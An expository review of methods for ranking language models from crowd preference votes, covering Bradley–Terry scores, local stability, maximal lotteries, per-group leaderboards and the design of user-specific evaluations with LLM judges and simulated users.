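The second row matters most because reviewing work was almost as common as technical assistance, but it is also the least certain. The category includes finding faults in software, which coding benchmarks test to some extent, and commenting on the tone of an email, which they don't. The prompts also came from one company's product, and programmers send many of them. According to a figure cited by Miller and Tang, 88% of people who use AI at work have non-technical jobs, so editing ordinary writing may be more common than the table suggests. The language assistance that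 was unrelated to most benchmarks in the Llama study is this kind of work.

Benchmarks have changed since 2025, and knowledge work now makes up a quarter of the Artificial Analysis index. But the index still has no category for everyday chat, which Arena's text leaderboard measures. This probably explains part of the difference between the two lists. IT之家 reported that in the week when Google's models took the first two places for chat, Anthropic kept its strong position on Arena's separate leaderboards for web development and agents. Visitors' votes on web development were therefore closer to the index. Different people may vote on the chat and web development leaderboards, so the change of task may not be the only reason.

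A benchmark that leaves out some of users' tasks can disagree with their votes even when all users have the same needs. Suppose model X scores 80 on coding and 60 on editing, while model Y scores 70 and 75. A benchmark that contains only coding puts X ahead by ten points. But someone who splits their time equally between coding and editing is better off with Y, which averages 72.5 to X's 70. If all users split their time this way, they should all choose Y, and the benchmark's designers can correct the ranking by adding editing tasks.

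The best model can differ between people who do different work, even when they judge every reply alike. For a person who does 80% coding, model X leads model Y by 76 to 71, but for one who does 80% editing, Y leads by 74 to 64. Separate scores for coding and editing are enough to predict this reversal if each person weights them by how they spend their time.

Separate scores won't help two people who consistently prefer different edits of the same email. To find out whether a gap between benchmark scores and users' preferences comes from missing tasks or from differences in taste, researchers can have several users judge the same replies to tasks the benchmark lacks. If the users largely agree with each other but not with the benchmark's ranking, the benchmark needs those tasks or a better way of scoring them.

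## How should conflicting preferences be turned into a ranking?

When people who want different replies vote on the same leaderboard, the rule for combining their votes affects whose favourite model appears near the top. How much people differ is still uncertain, but suppose that large groups of users consistently prefer different models.

### What a single score leaves out

In that case, a Bradley–Terry score is close to an average. Haghtalab and colleagues note that if every pair of models is compared equally often, the method produces the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule that amounts to comparing average win rates. A model that most people place fairly high can therefore outrank one that a large minority likes best.

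Suppose models A to E are so similar that users like them equally, while model F has a very different style. Suppose also that 60% of users prefer any of the five to F, and 40% prefer F to any of the five. Each of the five wins 60% of its comparisons with F and 50% of those with the other four, so its average win rate is 52%. F's is 40%. A to E therefore take the top five places, and 40% of users could try all five without finding the model they would like best.

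The Bradley–Terry formula fits these votes perfectly, because a gap of 0.41 between F's score and the others' gives the observed 60%. Checking how well the scores predict votes would therefore reveal no problem.

Looking more closely at the totals for each pair of models wouldn't help either, because populations with different preferences can produce the same totals. Haghtalab and colleagues describe two populations that rank six models. In the first, 60% of users rank them from A (best) to F (worst) and 40% rank them in the reverse order. The second consists of ten equal groups with different rankings, but every group has A, B or C as its favourite and puts F fourth. In both populations, users split 60 to 40 in favour of the same model in each pair, so Bradley–Terry gives the same ranking, and no number of anonymous single votes can distinguish the two. A top three of A, B and C includes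 everyone's favourite in the second population, but in the first it consists of the three models that 40% of users like least.

### A place for every large group

One remedy borrows a standard from the theory of electing committees. *The Condorcet Principle for Multiwinner Elections* (2017) introduced local stability, and Haghtalab and colleagues apply it to every top section of a leaderboard: the top two, the top three and so on. A list of k models is locally stable if, for every model X that is not on it,

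share of users who prefer X to all k listed models ≤ 1/k

If k places are shared equally among all users, each 1/k of the users is entitled to one place, so any group larger than 1/k has a fair claim to a model it likes. The table applies the rule to the example in which F comes last.

| Length of list (k) | Limit (1/k) | Users who prefer F to the whole list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 40% |
| 2 | 50% | 40% |
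| 3 | 33% | 40% |
| 4 | 25% | 40% |
| 5 | 20% | 40% |

The Bradley–Terry ranking breaks the rule from third place on, and by fifth place the excluded group is twice the permitted size. Moving F up to third place would fix this. The rule allows any model to come first, because the limit for a list of one is 100%. It therefore does not help people who only try the top model.

No method can always meet the 1/k limit. *Six Candidates Suffice to Win a Voter Majority* (Charikar, Lassota and colleagues, 2024) describes elections in which, whichever k candidates win, about 2/(k + 1) of voters prefer some other candidate to all the winners. With five winners, that is about 33% of voters, above the 20% limit. The paper also proves a weaker guarantee, that every election has a list of six candidates such that no other candidate is preferred to all six by a majority of voters. *A few good choices* (2025)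 reduces the six to five.

### How the pluralistic ranking works

Haghtalab and colleagues aim to get within a constant factor of the limit. They adapt an algorithm from *Approximately Stable Committee Selection* (2019), which needs everyone's complete ranking, so that it works with a limited number of pairwise comparisons per user.

To fill k places, the software starts with sets of k/2 models. It assigns each set a probability, creating a lottery in which few users would prefer any one outside model to a randomly drawn set. It then keeps the set that leaves the fewest users dissatisfied. A user counts as dissatisfied if a random draw from the lottery would offer something better than the chosen set more than about three-quarters of the time. The dissatisfied users, at most about a quarter of the total, determine half of the remaining places in the same way. The process repeats with those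 who are still dissatisfied, now at most about a sixteenth of all users, until the list is full.

The guarantee limits the share of all users who might still prefer some outside model to the whole list. Users satisfied in the first round contribute at most 8/k to this share, those in the second at most 4/k, and those in the third at most 2/k. The limit keeps halving, so the total is at most 16/k. Estimating preferences from a sample of users raises the constant from 16 to about 19 with precise estimates and 39 with rougher ones. To produce a full ranking, the software joins lists of one, two, four, eight and more models, which multiplies the constant by four.

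These guarantees are too weak to matter for the lists people read. For five places, 16/k is 320% of users, which rules nothing out. Even without sampling error, the guarantee for a full ranking gives no information about the top 64. Charikar and colleagues lowered the constant to 9.82, but only for voters who provide full rankings. The case for the method therefore depends on how it performs in practice.

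It also needs many comparisons from each user, and the number grows roughly in proportion to k. In one simulated run that chose five of 20 models, the median user made 38 comparisons and the busiest made 98. In a run that ranked all 20 models, the median was 24. A simpler version, which adds one model at a time and has no strong guarantee, reduced the median to five but needed 74,150 users instead of 39,080. Arena's voters averaged fewer than three votes each in the January 2024 data.

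The software also has to choose each user's next pair based on earlier answers, so Haghtalab and colleagues couldn't run it on votes Arena had already collected and simulated users instead. Each simulated user belonged to one of the 20 largest topics in a 2025 Arena dataset and had a personal ranking scattered around the Bradley–Terry ranking for that topic. With little scatter, the overall Bradley–Terry ranking broke the 1/k limit for lists of four and five. With moderate scatter, it did so only for lists of five, and with a lot of scatter it never did. Both new methods stayed within the limit for every list length.

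This failure looks less serious because the missing model was a March 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose later release ranked first overall. The preview came first in the two largest topics, which have 30% of the simulated users, but sixth overall. That 30% share is above the limits for lists of four and five but below the limit for three, which matches where the ranking failed. The simulation also assigns each user to a single topic, while real people ask about many.

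### When preferences go round in a circle

Some conflicting preferences can't be turned into a sensible ranking. Suppose three equal groups rank three models as A, B, C; as B, C, A; and as C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one. Whichever model is ranked first, two-thirds of users prefer one of the others. This is Condorcet's paradox. Bradley–Terry gives all three models the same score and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair, but the actual split in each pair is two to one.

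Such cycles seem to matter little at the top of real leaderboards. Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026), in *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*, examined Arena results for four tasks. In each task, one model beat every other, making it a Condorcet winner. The results for text and web search contained no cycles. For image generation, a model labelled B beat D in 52% of comparisons, D beat C in 52%, and C beat B in 51%, but margins that small could easily be due to chance. For questions about images, Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, which beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which beat Gemini 2.0 Flash. The comparison included only models with public prices, as few as five for text, so a full leaderboard could contain more cycles.

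*Beyond Arrow* (2026) reports cycles in 51 of 57 MMLU subjects, but its "voters" were measures such as accuracy, speed and output length. It also counted a subject if any three measures produced a cycle among any three models. This shows that criteria conflict, not that users' preferences form cycles.

### Maximal lotteries

*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving each model a probability instead of a rank. The method, called a maximal lottery, starts from the margin between each pair of models. To calculate the margin, subtract losses from wins and divide the result by the number of comparisons. A model that wins two of every three comparisons and loses the third has a margin of 1/3.

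In a hypothetical game, two players each name a model without knowing the other's choice. The first player receives their model's margin over the other player's model, and the other player loses the same amount. The table shows the first player's payoffs for the cycle.

| First player names | Other names A | Other names B | Other names C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1/3 | −1/3 |
| B | −1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
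| C | 1/3 | −1/3 | 0 |

A player who always names A loses to one who names C, so choosing at random is better. Suppose the first player names the models with probabilities p(A), p(B) and p(C). The first player's average payoff is (p(C) − p(B))/3 against A, (p(A) − p(C))/3 against B, and (p(B) − p(A))/3 against C. These three payoffs add to zero, so the lowest can't be above zero. It reaches zero only if all three probabilities are equal. The maximal lottery therefore gives each model a probability of one third.

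For any number of models, the lottery is the set of probabilities that makes the worst average margin as high as possible. That worst margin is always zero, so a model drawn from the lottery wins at least half its comparisons, on average, against any fixed rival. The lottery can be used without assigning models to users at random. The models with positive probabilities can serve as a shortlist, or a company can use the probabilities to set the share of requests it sends to each model. Linear programming, a standard technique, finds the probabilities, so a buyer can also add limits on cost or speed.

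If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery gives it a probability of 1, but Bradley–Terry may not rank that model first. Suppose A wins 51% of comparisons against B and 51% against C, while B wins 90% against C. B has the higher average win rate, 69.5% against 51%, and comes first under Bradley–Terry, but the lottery selects A. The choice between A and B matters little here, since users are almost evenly split between them.

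The lottery has a clearer advantage when a company enters several copies of a model. Suppose B's developer adds an identical copy of B to the cycle. A now has two opponents it usually beats and one it usually loses to, so its average win rate rises from 50% to 56%, and Bradley–Terry ranks it first. The lottery still gives A and C a third each, and B and its copy share the remaining third. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that voting rules protect against copied models in this way but not against copied prompts. Nash averaging, a related method that *Deviation Ratings* (2025) describes as a rediscovery of maximal lotteries, can also protect against repeated tasks.

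But the maximal lottery never picks F, which 40% prefer. Each of A to E beats F by a margin of 0.2, so giving F any probability would lower the lottery's worst result.

### What the robust version adds

The lottery can also change abruptly with the mix of voters. In an example from Khalaf and colleagues, English speakers prefer model 1 to models 2 and 3, and model 2 to model 3. Spanish speakers agree except that they prefer model 3 to model 1, which creates a cycle. All the margins are 0.6. If 51% of voters are English speakers, the lottery always picks model 1. If 49% are, it picks models 1 and 3 with a probability of 49.5% each and model 2 with a probability of 1%.

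Khalaf and colleagues therefore calculate each group's margins separately and choose the lottery whose worst result across a range of possible group mixes is best. The parameter ρ sets how much of the total weight can move between groups. Setting ρ = 0 gives the ordinary maximal lottery for the observed mix, while ρ = 1 allows any mix, including one of a single group.

In the example with F, suppose the analyst knows which users are in the 60% group and which are in the 40% group. With ρ = 1, the robust lottery gives F a probability of one half and A to E together the other half. In either group, it wins at least 25% of comparisons against any model, whereas the ordinary lottery would win no comparisons against F in the 40% group. With ρ = 0.2, the 40% group's weight can range from 20% to 60%, and the robust lottery gives F a probability of one quarter.

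At ρ = 1, group size no longer matters, so F would get one half even if its supporters made up 1% of users. Whoever defines the groups therefore has a lot of influence over the result. Local stability avoids this problem because it protects any group above a certain size, including groups nobody has identified.

Khalaf and colleagues tested the method on 37,109 Arena votes from 2025 on 23 models, grouped by the language of the prompt. About 71% were in English and the rest in Polish, Russian or Chinese. The ordinary lottery chose only Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust lottery also gave some probability to DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. On votes held back for testing, larger values of ρ improved the win rate in the worst-served language group and slightly reduced it in the best-served ones. The gap between win rates on the fitting votes and the test votes fell from about six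 percentage points to two.

Part of the improvement may come from averaging out noise. With 23 models there are 253 pairs, so the 2,565 Chinese votes amount to about ten per pair. Any single model will do badly against some rival by chance, and a mixture of four models reduces the effect of such results even if the groups have the same tastes. The clearest examples of disagreement are also based on few votes. Gemini 2.0 Flash lost to Opus 4 in English (54 votes) but beat it in Polish (17), Russian (10) and Chinese (5).

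On HUMAINE's votes for 15 models, with voters grouped by ethnicity, the robust lottery again served the worst-served groups better and the best-served groups modestly worse. It also spread its probability over more models when voters were grouped by politics. Khalaf and colleagues didn't report results by age, although age made the most difference in HUMAINE's own rankings.

### A ranking for each group

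A more familiar option is to publish several rankings. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, fitted 389 Bradley–Terry rankings to Arena votes, one for all voters and the others for groups defined by language, language family, task or a combination of these. They looked for a few rankings that together cover most votes, where a ranking covers a vote if it gave the winning model at least a chosen probability of winning. Five rankings covered over 96% of 89,193 votes with a clear winner, while the overall ranking covered 21% at the same threshold. Moondra and colleagues conclude that the vast majority of users fall into one of five clusters.

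Coverage can't show that, because a vote counts as covered if it fits any of the five rankings. A ranking with large gaps between the models and the same ranking in reverse order would together cover every vote, even if people had voted at random. The researchers also measured coverage on the same votes they used to fit the rankings. Some groups had as few as 50 votes, about two appearances for each of the 52 models, and samples that small tend to produce large gaps.

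They also report that 72% of the votes with a clear winner are cancelled out by an opposite vote on the same two models. That would happen even without groups of voters with different preferences if the better model won 64% of the time. Their finding that models were further apart within language groups than within random groups of votes is stronger evidence for such groups, if the random groups were as small as the language groups.

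Small groups can also lack the comparisons needed to rank every model. In Italian creative writing, voters preferred a Llama model to a GPT model and OpenAI's o3 to an Amazon model. The software ranked all four together, even though nobody had compared either model in the first pair with either model in the second.

### Choosing a method

The methods answer different questions, so the best choice depends on who is using the result.

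| Method | For a buyer | For a developer | For a regulator | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overall score | The model voters like best on average | Whether a new version does better overall | Almost nothing about who is badly served | Fewest votes, and easy to read |
| Pluralistic ranking | A shortlist with something for each large group | Whether a model has a large following that its average hides | Whether the shortlist leaves out a large group, but not which one | Many votes per person, and a higher place no longer means a better average |
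| Robust lottery | A set of models to offer together | Whether a model helps a group that others serve badly | How the worst-served group fares | Group labels, enough votes in every group, and probabilities that are hard to explain |
| Separate rankings | The best model for people like the buyer's users | Which groups prefer a rival | How results differ between groups | For ten equally precise rankings, about ten times the votes |

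There is a strong case for keeping the single score as the default. Gharat and colleagues found a Condorcet winner in all four Arena tasks, and when there is one, an ordinary maximal lottery adds nothing. The exact formula may also matter little. *DashArena* (2026), which tests models that build data dashboards, ranked eight models in the same order using Bradley–Terry, a similar formula based on the bell curve, and plain average win rates. However, an LLM judge cast those votes, so the result is weak evidence about conflicting human tastes. In HUMAINE, where people voted, the average shift in rank between age groups probably corresponds to only a few percentage points in win rate. Publishing many rankings also gives companies more chances to advertise a first place, and some of those first places will be due to luck.

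*Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) objects that combined preference votes reward answers that seem helpful but do little to ensure that answers are correct, honest or safe. It argues for breaking results down so that users can see what lies behind them. The objection is a good reason to publish more than votes, but not to replace Bradley–Terry with another voting rule. Lotteries and pluralistic rankings also count votes without checking whether they are well founded, so they would protect a group's mistaken preferences too.

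The single score is weakest when people use it to draw up a shortlist. A leaderboard could fix part of this problem without collecting more votes by showing near-identical versions of a model as one entry, which would move F from sixth place to second. This wouldn't help the 40% in the population that ranks six distinct models in opposite orders. To find out whether such a group exists, a leaderboard's operators would have to ask the same people for more votes.

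## How can an evaluation be designed for a particular group of users?

A university choosing a coding assistant for students new to Python could follow the nine-stage checklist that Itzhak and colleagues published with their coding experiment: define the users, build profiles, choose tasks, rewrite the prompts, run the models, check correctness, judge the replies, combine the judgements and validate the result. The checklist is useful because something different can go wrong at each stage, but they haven't tested whether people end up happier with a model chosen this way.

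### Users and their profiles

The definition should state who the users are and what decision the evaluation will inform. "Students" may be too broad, since someone in the first week of the course and someone repeating it may want different explanations. The staff can check this by splitting the students into two groups by experience and comparing their win rates. If the rates differ by more than chance would explain, a single result for all students will mislead some of them.

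A profile lists what the users ask for and how they judge replies. For beginner Python students, Itzhak and colleagues suggest drawing on course surveys and forum questions. These might show that the students need simple explanations, little advanced syntax and step-by-step debugging help. They recommend leaving a preference blank when there is no evidence for it, and manually checking any profile that a language model has written.

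The main danger is that the writer of a profile fills gaps in the evidence with a stereotype. In the coding experiment, the invented Advanced Developer wanted little guidance, but the profile based on an advanced YouTube channel favoured tutorial-style explanations. To find where they are guessing, two members of staff can write profiles independently from the same evidence and look for large differences. They can also leave some students' real choices between replies out of the evidence, then test whether a judge predicts those choices better with the profile than without it.

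### Tasks and prompts

The tasks should match what the users do. The staff could draw 200 questions at random from last term's course forum and sort them by type. If a third of the questions have no counterpart in the benchmark they planned to use, its results will not cover that third. The forum may also miss the most basic questions, which students may put only to a chatbot.

Benchmark problems, unlike real requests, have to be rewritten to suit a group of users, and rewriting can change the task. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B rewrote the one-bit problem for the Advanced Developer as a request for embedded-device code with a 200-millisecond time limit, a 1 MB memory limit and protection against conflicts between parallel threads. The original problem has none of these constraints. Qwen's version for the Beginner included two worked examples, which could make the problem easier.

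The staff will catch some of these changes by running the original tests on the new replies, and they can use neutral paraphrases to measure the effect of rewording alone. Neither check measures whether the prompts resemble what students write, so the staff can also mix rewritten prompts with real ones and ask a tutor to tell them apart. A more cautious method, which Itzhak and colleagues used for HumanEval+, is to leave the problem unchanged and put a short introduction about the user before it. The prompts should not be written by a model that is being evaluated.

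### Running the models and checking correctness

All the models should run under the same conditions, and the staff should record each model's version, hidden instructions and randomness settings. A single reply to a prompt may be unusually good or bad, so collecting a second set of replies will show how often the winner changes by chance.

An automatic test, the obvious way to check whether code is correct, can measure something other than success for the user. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark for customer service agents. The benchmark passes an agent if the company's database ends up in the expected state. Participants rated the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that the benchmark had failed, and a failure or only a partial success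 in 33% of those it had passed. Some of the benchmark's tasks are faulty, and participants may have missed errors in the database, so an evaluator has to read some of the disputed cases to find out whether the test or the user was wrong.

### When software plays the user

Many tasks take several messages, so someone has to answer the model's questions, and evaluators often use another language model for this. Zhou and colleagues tested 31 of these simulated users on the same 165 tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users.

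The simulated customers were easier to deal with than people. They volunteered more details at the start and complained less. About 49% of GPT-4o's messages contained polite language, compared with 15% of people's, and 1% were short, compared with 29%. On a 0-to-100 index of similarity to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. Instructing GPT-5-mini to behave more like the participants brought some features of its behaviour closer to theirs but lowered its overall score from 70.9 to 64.6.

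The main experiment used a single agent, so it doesn't show whether simulated users change which agent does best. If they raised every agent's success rate equally, the ranking would stay the same. But an agent that is good at getting information from vague users gains little from that skill when the simulated user has already supplied everything. Beginners often leave out details, so for them this skill could determine which agent is best.

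Simulated users can also hide the differences that a group-specific evaluation is meant to find. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) cites earlier studies in which simulated users gave poor estimates of agents' performance and obscured disparities between demographic groups. How simulated users behave also depends on the model that plays them. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) reports that when the RealUserSim project gave different models identical instructions on how to behave, the rate of obvious role-play ranged from 0% to 19.4%.

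Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users for a broad comparison of agents, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. If the agents' ranking changes in the smaller set, the results with simulated users can't justify choosing an agent for real users.

### Separating framing from judging

An evaluation for students changes both the prompts and the standard for judging replies, and either change could affect which model wins. A crossed design separates the two effects by having every model answer both the generic and the personalised prompts. Judges then assess each set of replies twice, once by a general standard and once by the students' standard. The table gives invented win rates for model X against model Y.

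| | General standard | Students' standard |
|---|---|---|
| Generic prompts | 60% | 40% |
| Personalised prompts | 65% | 70% |

Under the general standard, switching from generic to personalised prompts raises X's win rate from 60% to 65%, so the effect of framing alone is +5 points. On generic prompts, switching from the general to the students' standard lowers it from 60% to 40%, so the effect of judging alone is −20 points. If the two effects added up, X would win 60 + 5 − 20 = 45% of comparisons with personalised prompts and the students' standard. It wins 70%, and the extra 25 points are the interaction. Personalised prompts therefore raise X's win rate by 30 points under the students' standard, compared with 5 under the general one, perhaps because X now provides explanations that matter mainly to students.

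The coding experiment covered only the right-hand column. Malaviya and colleagues covered every cell except the one with personalised prompts and a general standard. Neither study can therefore show whether the effect of personalising the prompts depends on the standard used.

The judges should see the original task with both sets of replies, because a personalised prompt would reveal what the students want. The staff could also add developers' prompts and a developers' standard to show how developers rate the replies to students' prompts.

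For two models and 200 tasks, the four cells require 800 replies and 800 comparisons. LLM judges should see every pair in both orders, which produces 1,600 verdicts.

### Can an LLM judge stand in for the users?

Students are the best source of information about what students prefer, but 800 comparisons take a long time to read. An LLM judge with a student profile is much cheaper, but its measured accuracy depends on whose judgement researchers compare it with. The 90% agreement reported in *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* was with annotators who, like the judge, were rating on behalf of someone else. That agreement corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of 0.80, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

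He and colleagues set a harder test by predicting what particular people had chosen. The options were reply A, reply B and neutral, so random guessing would be right a third of the time. A judge given no information about the person was right 45% of the time on which reply was less harmful and 50% on which was more helpful. Given eight of the person's earlier judgements and their spoken reasons, the researchers' recommended set-up reached 58% and 56% respectively. Accuracy was about three to four points higher on average with examples from the right person than with examples from someone else. Even so, the method didn't clearly beat guessing each person's most frequent answer.

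Helpfulness judgments were especially hard to predict for people who often chose neutral. The annotators didn't judge any replies a second time, so it is unclear how much of the remaining error comes from their inconsistency.

An LLM judge can be wrong about many individual users' preferences and still estimate a group's win rate well, provided its errors don't favour one model. Giving the judge a persona can have almost no effect on its ratings, as happened with most judge models in *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation*. An evaluator can detect this by having the judge rate the same replies with and without the persona.

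### How much the judge's instructions matter

LLM judges are inconsistent even when the same evaluation is repeated. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) studied the judge for Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult coding and mathematics prompts. The judge, GPT-4.1, repeatedly compared the same replies from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini. Yorke varied the judge's instructions and counted the prompts whose verdict changed between a win, a loss and a tie. Some verdicts would change even with the same instructions, so the last column subtracts the average rate of change when each version was rerun.

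| Change to the judge's instructions | Change in overall score | Prompts with a different outcome | Excess over reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | About 1 point | 21.2% | |
| Describe the task as coding assistance | +0.5 | 23.3% | 3.8 points |
| Put accuracy first | −0.5 | 26.9% | 6.7 points |
| Give only the verdict, without reasoning | −4.1 | 41.6% | 28.2 points |

The overall score hardly moved on a rerun because most of the changes cancelled out. Between the first two runs, verdicts shifted towards one model on 56 prompts and towards the other on 49. A score averaged over hundreds of prompts may therefore be steady enough to compare two models even when individual verdicts are too unsteady to show which reply suits a user. Small changes in the score still matter on a crowded leaderboard, where three runs with identical instructions placed GPT-4.1 mini 11th, 7th and 11th among 28 models.

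The verdict-only judge was the most consistent of the four, changing 5.6% of outcomes when rerun. But it called 43.5% of prompts ties, compared with 18.5% for the default judge. Yorke had no human verdicts to show which judge was more accurate, so consistency alone isn't enough reason to choose one. The verdict-only instructions also left out other steps, such as writing a reference answer, so the missing reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

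Rewording instructions can change an LLM judge's results even when the meaning stays the same. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* compared five wordings of each set of judging instructions. Human annotators still agreed at a kappa of 0.80 when the wording differed. The LLM judges' agreement across wordings averaged 0.40 in the paper's main table and 0.24 in its text, compared with 0.89 when the wording stayed the same. Changing the wording changed 43.3% of rank positions when the judges marked factual answers from four models, but none on one set of everyday dialogues. Each test used only 100 examples, and the factual rankings may have been unstable partly because the models performed about equally well.

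Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, found a similar effect on HarmBench, which tests whether models comply with harmful requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used 12 versions of the judging instructions to assess the same replies from six models. Its estimate of how often DeepSeek V3 gave a harmful reply ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Changes in wording alone produced a range of up to 20.1 points. The ranking of the models was more stable, with an average Kendall correlation of 0.89 between versions, and only models in the middle regularly changed places. A harmful-reply rate from a single set of instructions is therefore a poor basis for deciding whether a model meets a fixed safety limit. Zhang had no human labels either, so the study doesn't show which version was right.

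In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, averaging scores across five wordings of the judge's instructions raised the correlation with human scores from 0.42–0.49 to about 0.54 on three datasets. Some of this gain may come from judging each reply five times rather than from varying the wording. Averaging is especially useful in a crossed design, where the instructions for the general standard and the students' standard necessarily differ. With only one wording of each, an effect of phrasing could be mistaken for an effect of the students' tastes.

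### Judges trained to follow stated criteria

Reward models are trained to predict which reply people prefer, and AI developers mostly use them to train chatbots. In *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, Jia, Song and colleagues (2025) trained reward models that also take a list of criteria as input, such as "concise and easy to read".

The researchers started with 10,794 LMArena votes on creative and everyday requests in which technical accuracy mattered little. Two annotators checked 50 of these and considered both replies acceptable in over 92% of cases. GPT-4o then read each prompt with its two replies and wrote one list of general criteria that would favour reply A and another that would favour reply B. Each vote therefore gave two training examples, with the same replies but opposite correct answers. Because real users' lists would be imperfect, the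 researchers made some lists worse by removing criteria, adding irrelevant ones or inserting some that favoured the other reply.

A four-billion-parameter model chose the correct reply about 95% of the time on topics and types of criteria kept out of the training data. GPT-4.1 chose correctly about 84% of the time with the same criteria. Seven ordinary reward models, which received no criteria, matched people's votes only 60% to 69% of the time.

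The 95% is how often the small model picked the reply for which GPT-4o had written the criteria, whether or not the voter had preferred that reply. The voters had not stated any criteria. The result shows that a small model can reliably tell which reply better fits a description, but not that it can predict people's choices. People who say they want concise answers might still choose differently when they see the replies.

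The User-Centric Subjective Leaderboard uses this judge to rank 12 models on 522 real requests from 87 topics. Visitors choose the topics and criteria they care about, and the software ranks the models by their win rates against Gemini 2.0 Flash. DeepSeek-R1 came first for detailed analysis and last for concise answers, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the reverse. The Kendall correlation between the two rankings was −0.83.

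These rankings fall in the generic-prompt row of the crossed design, because only the judge received the criteria. The leaderboard is therefore most relevant to people who don't state their preferences in their prompts.

### How many comparisons are enough?

The staff should decide how many comparisons to collect before they see any results. Suppose X's true win rate is p, and they want an 80% chance of detecting that it differs from 50% with a two-sided test at the 5% level. Leaving ties aside, the number of comparisons is

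n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

For p = 0.6, this is (0.98 + 0.412)² / 0.01, or about 194. The table also gives the numbers for two other questions about a pair of groups.

| True win rates | Does one group prefer a model? | Do the two groups differ? | Do they prefer different models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 194 | 97 per group | 254 per group |
| 55% and 45% | 783 | 392 per group | 1,027 per group |
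| 52% and 48% | 4,904 | 2,452 per group | 6,438 per group |

With 97 comparisons per group, the staff can usually detect a gap between 60% among students and 40% among developers. To show that the ranking reverses, they also have to show that one group is above 50% and the other is below it. They need about 254 comparisons per group for an 80% chance of succeeding in both tests.

Detecting an interaction in the crossed design also takes more data, because the estimate combines the errors of all four cells. An interaction of 20 points takes nearly 200 comparisons per cell to detect if the cells are independent. Using the same tasks in every cell usually reduces that number.

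Ties increase the number of comparisons needed. If ties make up 43.5% of the verdicts, as they did with Yorke's verdict-only judge, and the analyst drops them, it takes about 343 comparisons to get 194 with a winner.

The formula also assumes independent comparisons, but a student who prefers X once is likely to prefer it again. If each student makes m comparisons and any two of them have a correlation of r, the total number of comparisons must be multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)r. With ten comparisons per student and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9, so the staff need about 369 comparisons from 37 students instead of 194 from about 20. Similarly, having three LLM judges assess the same two replies does not triple the sample.

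### Combining, validating and reporting

The staff should look at each quality separately before combining the judgements. They may find that X explains more clearly while Y follows instructions better. To choose an overall winner, they should fix the weights in advance and then repeat the calculation with equal weights. If the winner changes, the result depends on the weights as well as the models. If they combine several groups, they must also decide how much weight to give each group's preferences.

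The last stage is to check the procedure against real users. Students should compare randomly sampled pairs of replies without knowing which model wrote them, and judge some pairs twice. If students agree with their earlier verdicts 85% of the time but with the LLM judge only 60% of the time, the judge is missing something that matters to them. The sample should include very long replies, which the human check in the coding experiment left out. Itzhak and colleagues suggest recruiting annotators who resemble the profile and making the annotation less tiring.

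The published report should give correctness and preference separately. A single score can't show whether X won because its code worked more often or because students liked its explanations. A useful breakdown gives the share of tasks solved by both models, by only X, by only Y and by neither, with the preference result for each group.

The evaluation should also give the tie rate. If model X wins 57 comparisons, loses 38 and ties 5, its win rate excluding ties is 60%. The rate is also 60% if X wins 12, loses 8 and ties 80, but in that case most students would notice little difference between the models.

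The report should also show how much users differ beyond what chance would produce. Suppose many students each make 50 comparisons between models X and Y, and X's win rate averages 60%, with a standard deviation of 15 points between students. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 7 points, so the standard deviation of the students' true win rates is about 13 points (√(15² − 7²)). If those true rates follow a bell curve, nearly a quarter of the students prefer Y.
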